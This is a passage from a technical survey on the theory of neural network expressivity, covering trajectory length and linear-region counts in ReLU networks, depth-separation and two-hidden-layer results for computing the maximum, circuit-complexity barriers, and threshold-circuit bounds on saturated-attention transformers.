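| σ/√2 (actual rate) | 2 |

The hard-tanh bound also leaves out a constant that applies once per layer. In a wide network without biases, the proof gives a per-layer factor of about 0.45·√σ, which exceeds 1 only if σ² is above about 25. But the conclusion still holds here, because growth in these networks starts at σ² = 1, according to the formula of Poole and colleagues.

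For He initialisation, Hanin and colleagues calculated the average more precisely. In a ReLU network with d inputs, m outputs and hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … units, the expected length of the output curve, divided by the length of the input curve, is approximately

C·√(m/d)·exp(−(5/8)·(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)),

where C depends only on m and is close to 1. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, 20 hidden layers of 100 units shrink a curve to about 88% of its length on average, and 20 layers of 20 units to about 54%. The variance of the ratio is at most m/d at any depth, so the low average does not conceal frequent, enormous stretching. A deep network can still stretch some curves exponentially if the direction that each layer stretches most lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most, but independent random layers rarely line up in this way.

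To test the formula, Hanin and colleagues passed a line segment through networks with five inputs and five outputs, using 500 random initialisations for each architecture. The average lengths closely followed the prediction and fell with depth, fastest in narrow networks. Lengths also fell modestly in smaller experiments with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image, and with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

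Even when ReLU trajectories grow, their length is a poor measure of complexity. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying all its weights by a positive constant c multiplies its output by c^L and leaves the hinges in place. Raising σ² from 2 to 8 therefore doubles the stretching at every layer, but the network computes the same function multiplied by 2^L. Trajectories in hard-tanh networks can't grow this way because the units stay between −1 and 1, so a curve that becomes much longer has to turn back on itself.

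### Counting the regions of typical networks

The number of linear regions does not have this problem of scale, but it is also far below its maximum in random ReLU networks. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length and to the total number of units, regardless of how the units are divided into layers. The result assumes that the network is wide enough to keep its gradients moderate.

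A unit creates a hinge each time its weighted sum crosses a level set by its bias. Let V be the total distance the sum moves, up and down, as the input moves along the segment. If the probability density of the bias is never above B, the expected number of crossings is at most B × V. V doubles with every layer in the sawtooth, but it stays about the same from layer to layer in a wide random network at He initialisation, so each unit in the random network adds a roughly constant number of hinges. Raghu and colleagues were therefore right to connect length with transitions, but at the standard scale the connection implies few transitions.

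Kogan and colleagues' count of about one piece per unit holds for biases of any scale above zero, but the scale does affect where the hinges lie. They calculated that, on average, half of layer l's hinges fall within σ_b·√(l/2) of zero.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extended the bound to more inputs. For a network with N units in total and d inputs, with N at least d, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most

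(T·N)^d / d!,

where T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The theorem requires both to stay within limits. At He initialisation, depth affects T only through the sum of 1/width over the layers, which is small if the network is much wider than it is deep.

A single hidden layer of N units with d inputs divides the whole input space into about N^d/d! regions, and Hanin and Rolnick found roughly the same number in deep random networks with N units in total. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the formula gives 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The folding construction gives the same architecture at least 34.7 million.

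When a network has fewer units than inputs, the theorem's bound on the total number of regions is only the 2^N that holds for every network. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for a small network that takes MNIST images, which have 784 inputs. The measurements on MNIST count regions along lines and planes through the input space, where the low counts are informative.

These counts changed little during training. Hanin and Rolnick trained several ReLU networks on MNIST for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), reaching 95–98% accuracy on new images. They counted pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialisation there was about one piece per unit. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered.

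A network might need more regions for a harder task, so Hanin and Rolnick also tried tasks that reward memorisation. They replaced some MNIST labels with random ones, and separately trained the network with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for up to 5,000 points in the plane. The number of regions rose with the amount of memorisation, but stayed within a small multiple of its starting value. When there were too many points, training failed instead of producing many more regions. Neither the learning rate nor the initial weight scale changed this pattern.

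*The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports a similar gap between estimated region counts and upper bounds. Increasing the depth from two to four layers of 128 units raised the average estimate from 4,399 to about 7,060 regions, while the upper bound rose from 66 million to 4.36 × 10¹⁵. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites work on reinforcement learning in which the density of regions fell during training.

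Networks with exponentially many regions are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) avoids this problem by constraining the weights. Its networks have four units per layer, start with 2^L regions and keep them throughout a preliminary stage of training.

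### What the 2017 result still supports

The error in the length theorem does not affect the upper bound on activation patterns, because that bound concerns the maximum over all weights. Trajectories still grow exponentially in random networks with tanh or hard-tanh activations in the chaotic phase, where the growth reflects real complexity. But they do not grow this way in typical ReLU networks at the start of training, and the length theorem cannot explain why depth helps those networks.

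The theorem of Hanin and colleagues covers only initialisation, and training can change how trajectory length grows with depth. Raghu and colleagues found that a ReLU network for CIFAR-10 that started at σ² = 2 showed no exponential growth at first, but developed it during training as its weights became larger. A hard-tanh network for MNIST that started at σ² = 3 went from exponential to roughly linear growth.

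For the ReLU network, the larger weights may account for much of the extra length without adding pieces. The region counts on MNIST make this plausible, although they come from different networks and an easier task. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making networks easier to train than by making their functions more complex. But their evidence is about the number of regions, and two networks with the same number of regions can compute very different functions.

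## Functions that cannot be computed with fewer ReLU layers

Counting linear regions does not show whether a particular function needs many layers. Even the sawtooth needs only one hidden layer if that layer is wide enough. A function could need more layers either because a shallower network would take far too many units to approximate it, or because no shallower network of any width could compute it exactly. Some functions do take exponentially more units to approximate with one hidden layer than with two. But two hidden layers are always enough for exact computation. The proof dates only from October 2026 and refutes an earlier conjecture that some functions need more.

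### A function of the distance from the origin

In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) compared networks with one and two hidden layers. For every large enough number of inputs d, they constructed a probability distribution for the inputs and a function g with values between −2 and 2. This function is approximately radial, meaning its value depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can compute g with a width on the order of d^(19/4). But any network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c on that distribution, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d.

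Two hidden layers suit a radial function because the squared distance from the origin is a sum, x₁² + … + x_d². Each group of units in the first hidden layer approximates one of the squares, and the second hidden layer applies a one-dimensional function to their sum.

The lower bound for one hidden layer uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a combination of waves with various directions and frequencies. The output of a unit in the first hidden layer depends only on one weighted sum, w·x, so it stays the same when the input moves at right angles to w. The output contains only waves that run along w, so its transform lies on one line through the origin. The transform of a network with k such units lies on k lines.

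Eldan and Shamir chose the input distribution so that weighting the functions by it thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. The mean squared error then equals the squared distance between the transform of the weighted network, which lies inside k tubes, and the transform of the weighted g. Far from the origin, k tubes cover only about a k·e^(−d) fraction of all directions. Because g is radial, its transform spreads evenly over all directions, and a large share of it lies at high frequencies, far from the origin. Unless k is exponentially large in d, the tubes miss most of that share, and the network cannot remove the resulting error.

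This argument allows weights of any size and hardly depends on the activation, which could differ from unit to unit. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) uses the theorem to prove a similar gap for a simpler function, which is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. In the paper's training experiments on this function, adding depth improved learning more than adding width did.

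### The maximum of n numbers

Eldan and Shamir's theorem limits the width. With unlimited width, one hidden layer is enough for approximation, but exact computation can still require more. The standard test case is the maximum of n numbers. For two numbers, one hidden layer of three units is enough:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

To find the maximum of more numbers, the network can compare them in pairs, keep the larger number from each pair, and repeat until one number is left. This method takes three hidden layers for eight numbers, and log₂ n layers, rounded up, for n numbers.

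The maximum is the hardest case. Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each of which is plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 affine functions. So if some number of layers is enough to compute the maximum of n + 1 numbers, it is enough for every function of n inputs that a ReLU network can compute.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers, as Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu showed in 2017. When x₃ is 0, the maximum is max(x₁, x₂, 0), and its graph has creases along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A hidden unit creates a crease along an entire line, with the same change in slope all the way along, so a sum of hidden units can't have a crease that stops at the origin.

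Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that the tournament is optimal, so that even an unlimited width could not save a layer. The maximum of five numbers would then need three hidden layers. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture with a formula that needs only two:

max(x₁, …, x₅) = ½(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + Q − R₁₃ − R₁⁠₄ − R₂₃ − R₂₄).

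The terms follow three patterns:

P₁ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, max(x₁, x₃) + max(x₁, x₄))

Q = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)

R₁₃ = max(2x₅, x₁ + x₃, x₁ + x₂, x₃ + x₄)

The remaining P and R terms swap the roles of x₁ to x₄. In every term, the first hidden layer compares pairs, and the second makes one more comparison between the results.

If x₁ is the largest input, P₁ equals 2x₁ and the other eight terms cancel, because P₂ = R₂₃, P₃ = R₁₃, P₄ = R₁₄ and Q = R₂₄. For the inputs 5, 1, 2, 3 and 0, the sum in brackets is 10 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 6 − 7 − 8 − 6 − 6 = 10, and half of that is 5. The same cancellation works by symmetry if x₂, x₃ or x₄ is largest. If x₅ is largest, all nine terms equal 2x₅, and the formula gives x₅.

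Bakaev and colleagues then used this formula repeatedly to compute the maximum of n ≥ 4 numbers with

⌈log₃(n − 2)⌉ + 1

hidden layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. Three hidden layers can handle 11 numbers instead of 8, and four can handle 29 instead of 16.

### Two hidden layers are enough

In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended the two-layer result to twelve numbers. The researchers fixed a large family of terms similar to those above and had a computer solve exactly for the coefficients. This improved the general bound to ⌈log₆(n/2)⌉ + 1 hidden layers, and they conjectured that two are always enough. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, also used a computer search to find formulas for five to eight numbers. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*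 (2026) proves the six-number case without a computer.

Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need*. ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute every function that deeper ReLU networks can.

The proof represents functions as polytopes, which are solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions. A polytope's support function maps x to the largest dot product p·x over all points p in the polytope. The maximum of n numbers is the support function of a simplex with n corners, such as a triangle for n = 3 or a tetrahedron for n = 4. One hidden layer can compute the support functions of line segments, and their sum is the support function of a slanted box. A second hidden layer can take the maximum of that sum and one linear function, which adds a single point to the box, so two hidden layers can compute the support function of any pyramid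 with a slanted box as its base.

Cutting a polytope in two requires no extra layers, because the polytope's support function is the sum of the two pieces' support functions minus that of the face they share. Brunck and colleagues showed that the simplex is a combination of such pyramids, some with negative signs, plus lower-dimensional shapes. These shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, so they follow by induction. The paper gives two proofs, and the proof assistant Lean has checked one of them.

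These two-layer networks can be very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit construction with 2^O(n log n) units in the second hidden layer, fewer than the original proof needs. For ten numbers, its formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament needs four hidden layers but only about thirty units in total. Much smaller two-layer networks may exist, so the minimum number of units needed with two hidden layers is unknown.

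*A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves lower bounds on the width a ReLU network needs to compute the maximum of n inputs. With two hidden layers, the width must be at least about n²/8. If the network is narrower, one can set all but three of the inputs to very negative values so that no unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off as the other three vary. The first layer then acts as an affine map, so the second hidden layer would have to compute the maximum of three numbers by itself, which is impossible. For deeper networks, Safran repeats the argument one layer at a time. For large enough n, the width must be at least on the order of n^(4/3) with three hidden layers and n^(8/7) with four.

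### Lower bounds that survive

The older lower bounds on the number of layers still hold for restricted networks. Brunck and colleagues list several of them.

| Restriction on the network | Hidden layers needed for the maximum of n numbers |
|---|---|
| none | 2, for every n of at least 3 |
| all weights are whole numbers | ⌈log₂ n⌉ |
| all weights are finite decimals | at least ⌈log₃ n⌉ |
| no negative weights between hidden layers | at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ |
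| hinges only where two inputs are equal | at least on the order of log log n |

The bound for decimals is a special case of a theorem by Averkov, Hojny and Merkert. If no weight has a denominator divisible by the prime p, computing the maximum of n numbers takes at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers. The denominator of a finite decimal has no prime factors other than 2 and 5, so the theorem applies with p = 3. The formula of Bakaev and colleagues uses only denominators that are powers of two, so the same bound applies, and its number of layers is at most one more than the minimum for such weights.

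The theorem also implies that if a network with only two hidden layers computes the maximum of n numbers, its weights must have denominators divisible by every prime below √n, which takes on the order of √n bits. The combinatorial proof by Brunck and colleagues divides by n!, which contains all of those primes. Ordinary floating-point numbers are binary fractions, so a network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights can't compute the maximum of ten numbers exactly, even if it does all its arithmetic without rounding. It can still come very close on a bounded region. Reducing the depth to two hidden layers therefore depends on exact fractions as well as unlimited width.

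### Why stronger lower bounds are hard to prove

Researchers want to know whether each additional layer lets networks of limited size compute new functions. Telgarsky's theorem separates constant depth from depth that grows, and Eldan and Shamir's theorem separates depth two from depth three, counting the output layer. For years afterwards, nobody could prove that any larger constant depth is more powerful than depth three when the width is polynomial in the number of inputs.

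*Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) partly explains why it is hard to prove that some functions need more ReLU layers. Suppose a function separates polynomial-width ReLU networks of depth k ≥ 4 from those of some larger constant depth. Under mild conditions on the function and the input distribution, threshold circuits of depth k − 2 would then also be weaker than those of some larger constant depth. Proving this is an open problem for circuits of depth 3, and for circuits of depth 2 if the gates can have arbitrarily large weights.

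The proof starts from a network of constant depth whose weights may be huge. Vardi and Shamir approximate it by a network of about three times the depth with moderate weights. Most of the new layers act as a threshold circuit, and the rest convert between real numbers and bits. If the circuit could be reduced to depth k − 2, the whole network could be reduced to depth k. So if a function needs more than k layers, the threshold circuit built from its network cannot be reduced to depth k − 2.

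Threshold circuits of depth 4 or more pose a further obstacle, because natural proofs, a broad class of methods for proving circuit lower bounds, are unlikely to work against them. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, who named this class, showed that these methods would also provide a fast test for telling pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Cryptographers believe that no such test works on good pseudorandom functions, and threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute promising candidates for such functions.

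The barrier does not apply to separations between depth three and a larger constant depth. But Vardi and Shamir proved that the functions used in earlier separations can't separate these depths. For functions that are radial or depend on only one coordinate, depth-three networks are as powerful as networks of any larger constant depth, up to a polynomial increase in width.

*Every Layer Counts* (2026) has since proved an exponential depth hierarchy for ReLU networks, measured by mean squared error. The paper identifies no immediate consequences for threshold circuits, but notes that a sufficiently regular hierarchy of this kind would have some. The result therefore avoids Vardi and Shamir's conditions and leaves the circuit problem unsolved.

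### Binary inputs and exact outputs

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) avoids the barrier in another way. The inputs are n bits, as in a circuit, but the output is an exact real number. The function multiplies the square roots of the primes that the input bits select. With two bits, for the primes 2 and 3, the possible outputs are 1, √2, √3 and √6.

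A deep network can compute the product one factor at a time. If a is the product so far, the next layer computes

ReLU(a − M·xᵢ) + ReLU(a·√pᵢ − M·(1 − xᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the ith prime and M is a large constant. If xᵢ is 0, the second term vanishes and the result is a. If xᵢ is 1, the first term vanishes and the result is a·√pᵢ. This takes n + 1 layers with two units in each, provided that every layer can read its own input bit.

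Krishnan and Mossel proved that any network of depth d and width w that computes this function exactly must satisfy

w^d ≥ c·2^n

for some positive constant c. The proof follows the paths from the inputs and constants to the output. For a given input, the network's output is the sum, over all paths whose units are on, of the product of the weights along the path. (Paths that start at a 0 bit contribute nothing.) Each output is thus a sum of some of the same fixed numbers, one per path, and there are on the order of w^d paths. But no combination of the 2^n possible outputs with rational coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. Sums of fewer than 2^n fixed numbers could not all be independent in this way, so the network must have at least 2^n paths.

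For n = 100, ignoring the constant, the width must be at least about 1,000 with ten layers and about a million with five. The bound is unconditional and holds for weights of any size, but it depends entirely on infinite precision. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the first N binary digits of the output with size polynomial in n and N. A shallow circuit can therefore get exponentially close to the output with polynomially many gates.

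They also proved that a similar result for yes-or-no outputs would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Suppose that a threshold gate with whole-number weights outputs 1 when its weighted sum minus its threshold, z, is at least 0. Since z is a whole number, two ReLU units reproduce the gate exactly:

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 if z ≥ 0, and 0 if z ≤ −1.

Replacing every gate in this way turns a threshold circuit into a ReLU network with at most twice the depth and a similar width. So if no constant-depth ReLU network with polynomial width and weights of polynomially many bits can compute a particular explicit yes-or-no function, no threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute it either. That would put the function outside TC0, a lower bound that complexity theorists have sought for decades.

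Modest improvements to known lower bounds could prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. For the parity of n bits, the best lower bound on the number of wires in a threshold circuit of depth k has the form n^(1 + c/θ^k), with θ = 1 + √2. Safran notes that it would be enough to prove bounds of this form for every θ above 1, for certain problems as hard as any in NC1. Safran's bound for computing the maximum corresponds to θ = 2, but it concerns exact real outputs and does not carry over directly to circuits.

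## Saturated attention and its simulation by threshold circuits

Threshold circuits also limit what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute. To prove such a limit, theorists construct a shallow circuit for each input length that computes the same function as the transformer. This doesn't require proving lower bounds on circuits, which is difficult. The first proofs replaced softmax with simpler kinds of attention, because softmax gives every position some weight and requires exponentials, which are awkward to compute with circuits.

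### Heads that read a single position

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) studied hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, or on the first of these if several tie. This idealisation was plausible because other researchers had found that the most important heads in trained models focus on a few positions.

Hahn proved that no hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads computes parity at every length. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols to control where the heads attend. Suppose a position reaches the highest score a head could give when that position holds a 1. Fixing it to 1 then keeps the head from attending to lower-scoring positions, whatever symbols they hold. Hahn showed that a well-chosen set of fixed symbols does this for all the first-layer heads at once,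 so each first-layer vector depends on only a bounded number of the free symbols. The first layer can then be treated as part of the input, and the same argument applies to the second.

After L rounds, the output depends on at most c free symbols, where c depends on the network but not on the input length. The fixed symbols can make up as little as 1% of the input, so a long enough input has a free symbol that doesn't affect the output, even though flipping it changes the parity. Adding layers increases c, but for any fixed number of layers, c doesn't grow with the input length.

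The same argument shows that hard attention can't check whether brackets match. It doesn't apply to tasks like checking that a string contains no zeros, because fixing one symbol to 0 determines the answer. A single head can do this check by looking for a zero.

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, placed all hard-attention transformers in AC0, the class of constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits without threshold gates, by counting the bits each position needs to store. Each position starts with a record of its token, its index and the input length n. In each layer, it adds a copy of the record read by each of its H heads, so its own record becomes H + 1 times as long. For 1,000 binary tokens and one head, the record grows from 22 bits to 176 after three layers. Every score and vector in the original network is a function of these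 records, which have only O(log n) bits for a fixed number of layers. AND, OR and NOT gates can compute functions of so few bits in constant depth.

Hard attention can do more than find a symbol. Hao and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that uses it to recognise palindromes. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror position and marks any mismatch, and in the second, the last position attends to a mark if there is one. But hard attention can't compute majority, because majority is not in AC0. Trained transformers learn majority easily, so hard attention is too weak a model of real transformers.

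### Averaging over ties

Saturated attention differs from hard attention only when scores tie. Let M be the set of positions with the highest score, and |M| their number. The weight on position j is

1/|M| if j is in M, and 0 otherwise.

If a single position has the highest score, the head reads only that position, and if all positions tie, it averages over the whole input. Suppose five tokens have the scores 1, 3, 0, 3 and 2, and their values are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second and fourth tokens tie for the highest score, so the head averages their values, 0 and 1, and outputs 1/2.

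| Attention | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| saturated | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| softmax | 0.053 | 0.392 | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.144 | 0.589 |
| softmax, scores multiplied by 4 | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.505 |

Hahn's argument fails when a head can average over positions. If the head gives every position the same score regardless of its content, fixing a few symbols cannot draw attention away from the other positions. Hao and colleagues' bit-counting argument does not work either, because a head can average over any subset of the positions and so can produce exponentially many different values.

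The averaging head that computes majority is a saturated head whose scores are all equal. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) uses a version that returns the fractions of zeros and ones, which the feedforward block then compares.

In a long string, the difference d between the two fractions can be tiny. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers, solves this problem by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. It turns (d, 0) into (1, −1) if d is positive and (−1, 1) if d is negative, however small the difference (ignoring the small constant that real models add to avoid dividing by zero).

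In the same paper, one-layer transformers with ordinary softmax learned majority from strings averaging 50 bits and were tested on strings averaging up to 250 bits. The model without positional information generalised best, and the one with the standard sinusoidal positional encoding did worst.

### Growing weights and the saturated limit

The last row of the table shows why saturated attention might describe trained models. Doubling both the query and key matrices multiplies every score by four, which brings the softmax weights close to the saturated ones. After both matrices are doubled again, the fifth token's weight is below one in ten million. Tied scores stay tied, so the head still averages over the second and fourth tokens instead of attending to only one.

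Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues argued in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) that training pushes transformers toward saturation. They define the saturated version of a whole network f with weights θ as the limit of f(x; cθ) as c goes to infinity, wherever that limit exists. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes saturated networks as roughly those that stay stable as the weights grow.

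The evidence came from 104 saved checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters. The norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to √t, where t is the number of training steps. The direction of the weight vector became steadier during training. The weight norms of smaller language models, with 38 million parameters, also grew.

One explanation for the square root is that, by Pythagoras's theorem, a training step at right angles to the current weight vector increases the squared norm by the squared length of the step. If every step is like this and all have equal length, the squared norm is proportional to t after the early stages, so the norm grows as √t. In T5, the cosine similarity between the step and the weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero, so the steps were close to right angles to the weights.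 The step length was nearly constant, growing slowly.

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues also proved that if all the weights keep growing at the same rate, the network's output on each input approaches that of the saturated network. The theorem assumes endless training and growth throughout the network, but real training stops. Growth in proportion to √t is slow, since a tenfold increase in the norm takes a hundred times as many steps. Strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, can stop the growth, but in preliminary experiments the norm still grew when weight decay was set to its usual strengths.

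### Why the numbers need a limit

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith assume very little about the rest of the transformer in their proof. The functions that embed tokens, compute scores and process each position only have to be size-preserving, meaning that the number of bits in the output is at most a constant times the number in the input. Ordinary feedforward blocks meet this condition, but so do many functions that no real block computes.

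If the numbers can be arbitrary fractions, a transformer of this kind with one layer and one head can solve every yes-or-no problem about strings of bits. A position i that holds a 1 receives the value 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the ith prime, and a position that holds a 0 receives 0. The string 1011 gives

1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 = 59/70.

The denominator is 70 = 2 × 5 × 7, so the ones are in positions 1, 3 and 4. A head that attends equally to every position returns the average of the values, and multiplying by the length gives the sum. The block at one position can then recover the whole input and apply any yes-or-no function to it, including functions that no algorithm can compute. Every yes-or-no function is size-preserving because its output is a single bit.

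This construction puts an unlimited amount of information into one number. For a string of 100 ones, the denominator is the product of the first 100 primes, which takes 730 bits. To prevent this, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith allow only floats, which they define as fractions whose denominators are powers of two. They still set no fixed limit on the number of bits, but adding floats cannot produce a denominator that is a product of many different primes.

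Suppose a head adds 1,000 floats between 0 and 1, each a multiple of 1/1,024. The sum is also a multiple of 1/1,024, and its numerator is at most 1,024,000, which fits in 20 bits. In general, if n floats have O(log n) bits each, their sum also has O(log n) bits, because adding n numbers over a common denominator lengthens the numerator by about log₂ n bits.

The same limit holds for every number in the network. A token takes a constant number of bits and its position takes about log₂ n, so each initial vector has O(log n) bits. If the vectors that enter a layer have O(log n) bits, so do the scores, the averages and the vectors that leave it. The constant hidden in O(log n) may grow from layer to layer but does not depend on the input length. One vector can therefore store a count but not an arbitrarily large tree, which the network would have to spread over many positions.

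Division is only approximate because fractions such as ⅓ are not floats. The paper's definition is coarse and rounds ⅓ to ¼. This error doesn't change the result for majority, since the head divides the number of zeros and the number of ones by the same approximate length. The argument would still hold with a more accurate inverse that uses a few times log₂ n bits.

### A circuit for one layer

Functions of short numbers have simple circuits because a circuit can store a function of b bits as a table, built like the depth-three circuit for parity. A function with b input bits and d output bits needs at most (2^b + b + 1)·d gates. This bound is exponential in b, but if b = c·log₂ n, then 2^b = n^c, which is polynomial in n. For n = 1,000 and 20 input bits, each output bit needs at most about a million gates.

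To simulate a saturated head at position i, the circuit first computes the score of every position j in parallel. Each score depends only on the vectors at i and j, so a lookup table built as a depth-three circuit can compute it. In the five-token example, the scores are 1, 3, 0, 3 and 2.

The circuit then finds the maximum by comparing every pair of scores. A position has the highest score exactly when its score is at least as high as every other, which one AND gate can check from the comparisons. The results are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The circuit keeps the values at the positions marked 1 and replaces the others with zero, leaving 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0. These steps need only AND, OR and NOT gates, which would be enough for the whole layer if the head read just one position.

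The circuit now has to add up to n values, and this step needs threshold gates. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith first rewrite the values over a common denominator, then use the known result that threshold circuits can add n integers of O(log n) bits in constant depth. A simple version of such a circuit represents each number by turning on that many wires in a row. With three wires per row, for example, the numbers 3, 1 and 2 become 111, 100 and 110. Six of the nine wires are on, so the gate that checks for at least six outputs 1 and the gate that checks for at least seven outputs 0. A table converts the result back to binary. The circuit can add the positive and negative numbers separately. The number of wires stays polynomial because an integer with O(log n) bits is at most polynomial in n.

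Threshold gates also count the tied positions by adding up the marks. In the example, the selected values sum to 1 and two positions are tied. Both numbers are short, so a lookup table can be used to divide the first by the second, which gives ½, the output of the saturated head.

The feedforward block takes as input the old vector at its position and the outputs of the H heads. Since H is fixed, these inputs have O(log n) bits in total, so another table can compute the new vector. Tables also compute the initial embedding and the final yes-or-no decision.

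The simulation thus needs threshold gates only to add and count, the same operations that separate saturated from hard attention. No construction can avoid these gates, because a single saturated head can compute majority, which is outside AC0.

### Any fixed number of layers

The circuit for a layer has a depth D that does not depend on the length of the input. Connecting the circuits for L layers gives a depth of at most L × D, plus a constant for the embedding and the final decision, so the total depth does not depend on the input's length either. The number of gates grows at most polynomially with that length. Every problem that a saturated transformer with floats can solve is therefore in TC0.

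Polynomial size can still be enormous. In the construction for hard attention with one head, the record at each position doubles with every layer, which also doubles the exponent in the size of the tables. By the twelfth layer, the tables for the scores may need on the order of n^8,192 gates. The theorem still holds because the exponent is constant for any fixed number of layers, but the circuits are too large to replace transformers in practice.

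The theorem gives the same upper bound, TC0, for every fixed depth L. Extra layers may still help, because some problems in TC0 may need more layers than others. The theorem also does not imply that saturated transformers can solve every problem in TC0.

In *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits*, Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026) study a related model, in which transformers use exact real or rational numbers and fixed arithmetic circuits replace the feedforward blocks. They prove that these transformers compute only functions that can be computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits whose gates add any number of inputs, multiply two inputs, or return the sign of one input. Conversely, they prove that for any family of such circuits, a single transformer can simulate every circuit in the family. But that transformer has to receive a description of the circuit as part of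 its input, so the result does not show that a transformer could compute the same functions from the data alone.

### Uniform circuits

The 2021 proof does not guarantee uniform circuits. Its model allows a feedforward block to compute any size-preserving function, including uncomputable ones, and no program can write out the tables for those.

Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, built uniform circuits under stricter assumptions. Every number in the transformer has about c·log₂ n bits for some constant c, and longer results are truncated. Each score must be computable using memory proportional to the length of its input. Since that input has only O(log n) bits, computing a score takes only O(log n) memory, and a program can write out the table by computing the score for every possible input in turn.

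The program must also connect the parts, which Strobl does with a few nested loops over positions. For each position i, the program goes through every j, adds a circuit for the score and connects it to the vectors at i and j. It then connects all the scores to the circuit for the maximum, and so on up to the division. The loop counters run from 1 to n, so they also fit in O(log n) memory. Saturated transformers of this kind are therefore in uniform TC0. Because every value has the same limit on its length, the exponent in the table size no longer has to grow with each layer.

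*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) strengthened the result. The circuits meet the stricter, logarithmic-time uniformity condition, and the saturated transformer can do its arithmetic without rounding. This does not conflict with the prime-number construction, which relied on a block that could compute any function. Real feedforward blocks apply a fixed number of simple operations, and saturated transformers with such blocks stay within TC0 even when they compute with exact fractions.

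### How closely trained attention resembles the idealisation

To measure saturation, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a trained model by 1,000 and compared its internal vectors before and after. They used 100 sentences from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English texts. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet. For RoBERTa it was 0.65, though 0.94 in the layer before. BERT, which has nearly the same architecture as RoBERTa but was trained less, was less saturated. Untrained versions of these models had similarities near 0, except for T5. The small language models reached 1.00 after training.

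In the saturated versions of the small models, most heads either read about one position or averaged over about 41, the average number of positions available to a head. Saturated attention needs the first pattern to find a token and the second to count. A few heads in the better-performing model fell between the two patterns.

These measurements support saturated attention as an approximation of softmax attention, but they do not show that the two can solve the same problems. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can miss a small difference that changes a yes-or-no answer. The pretrained models were also small by current standards, and their inputs were cut off at 512 word pieces, whereas the theorem covers inputs of any length.

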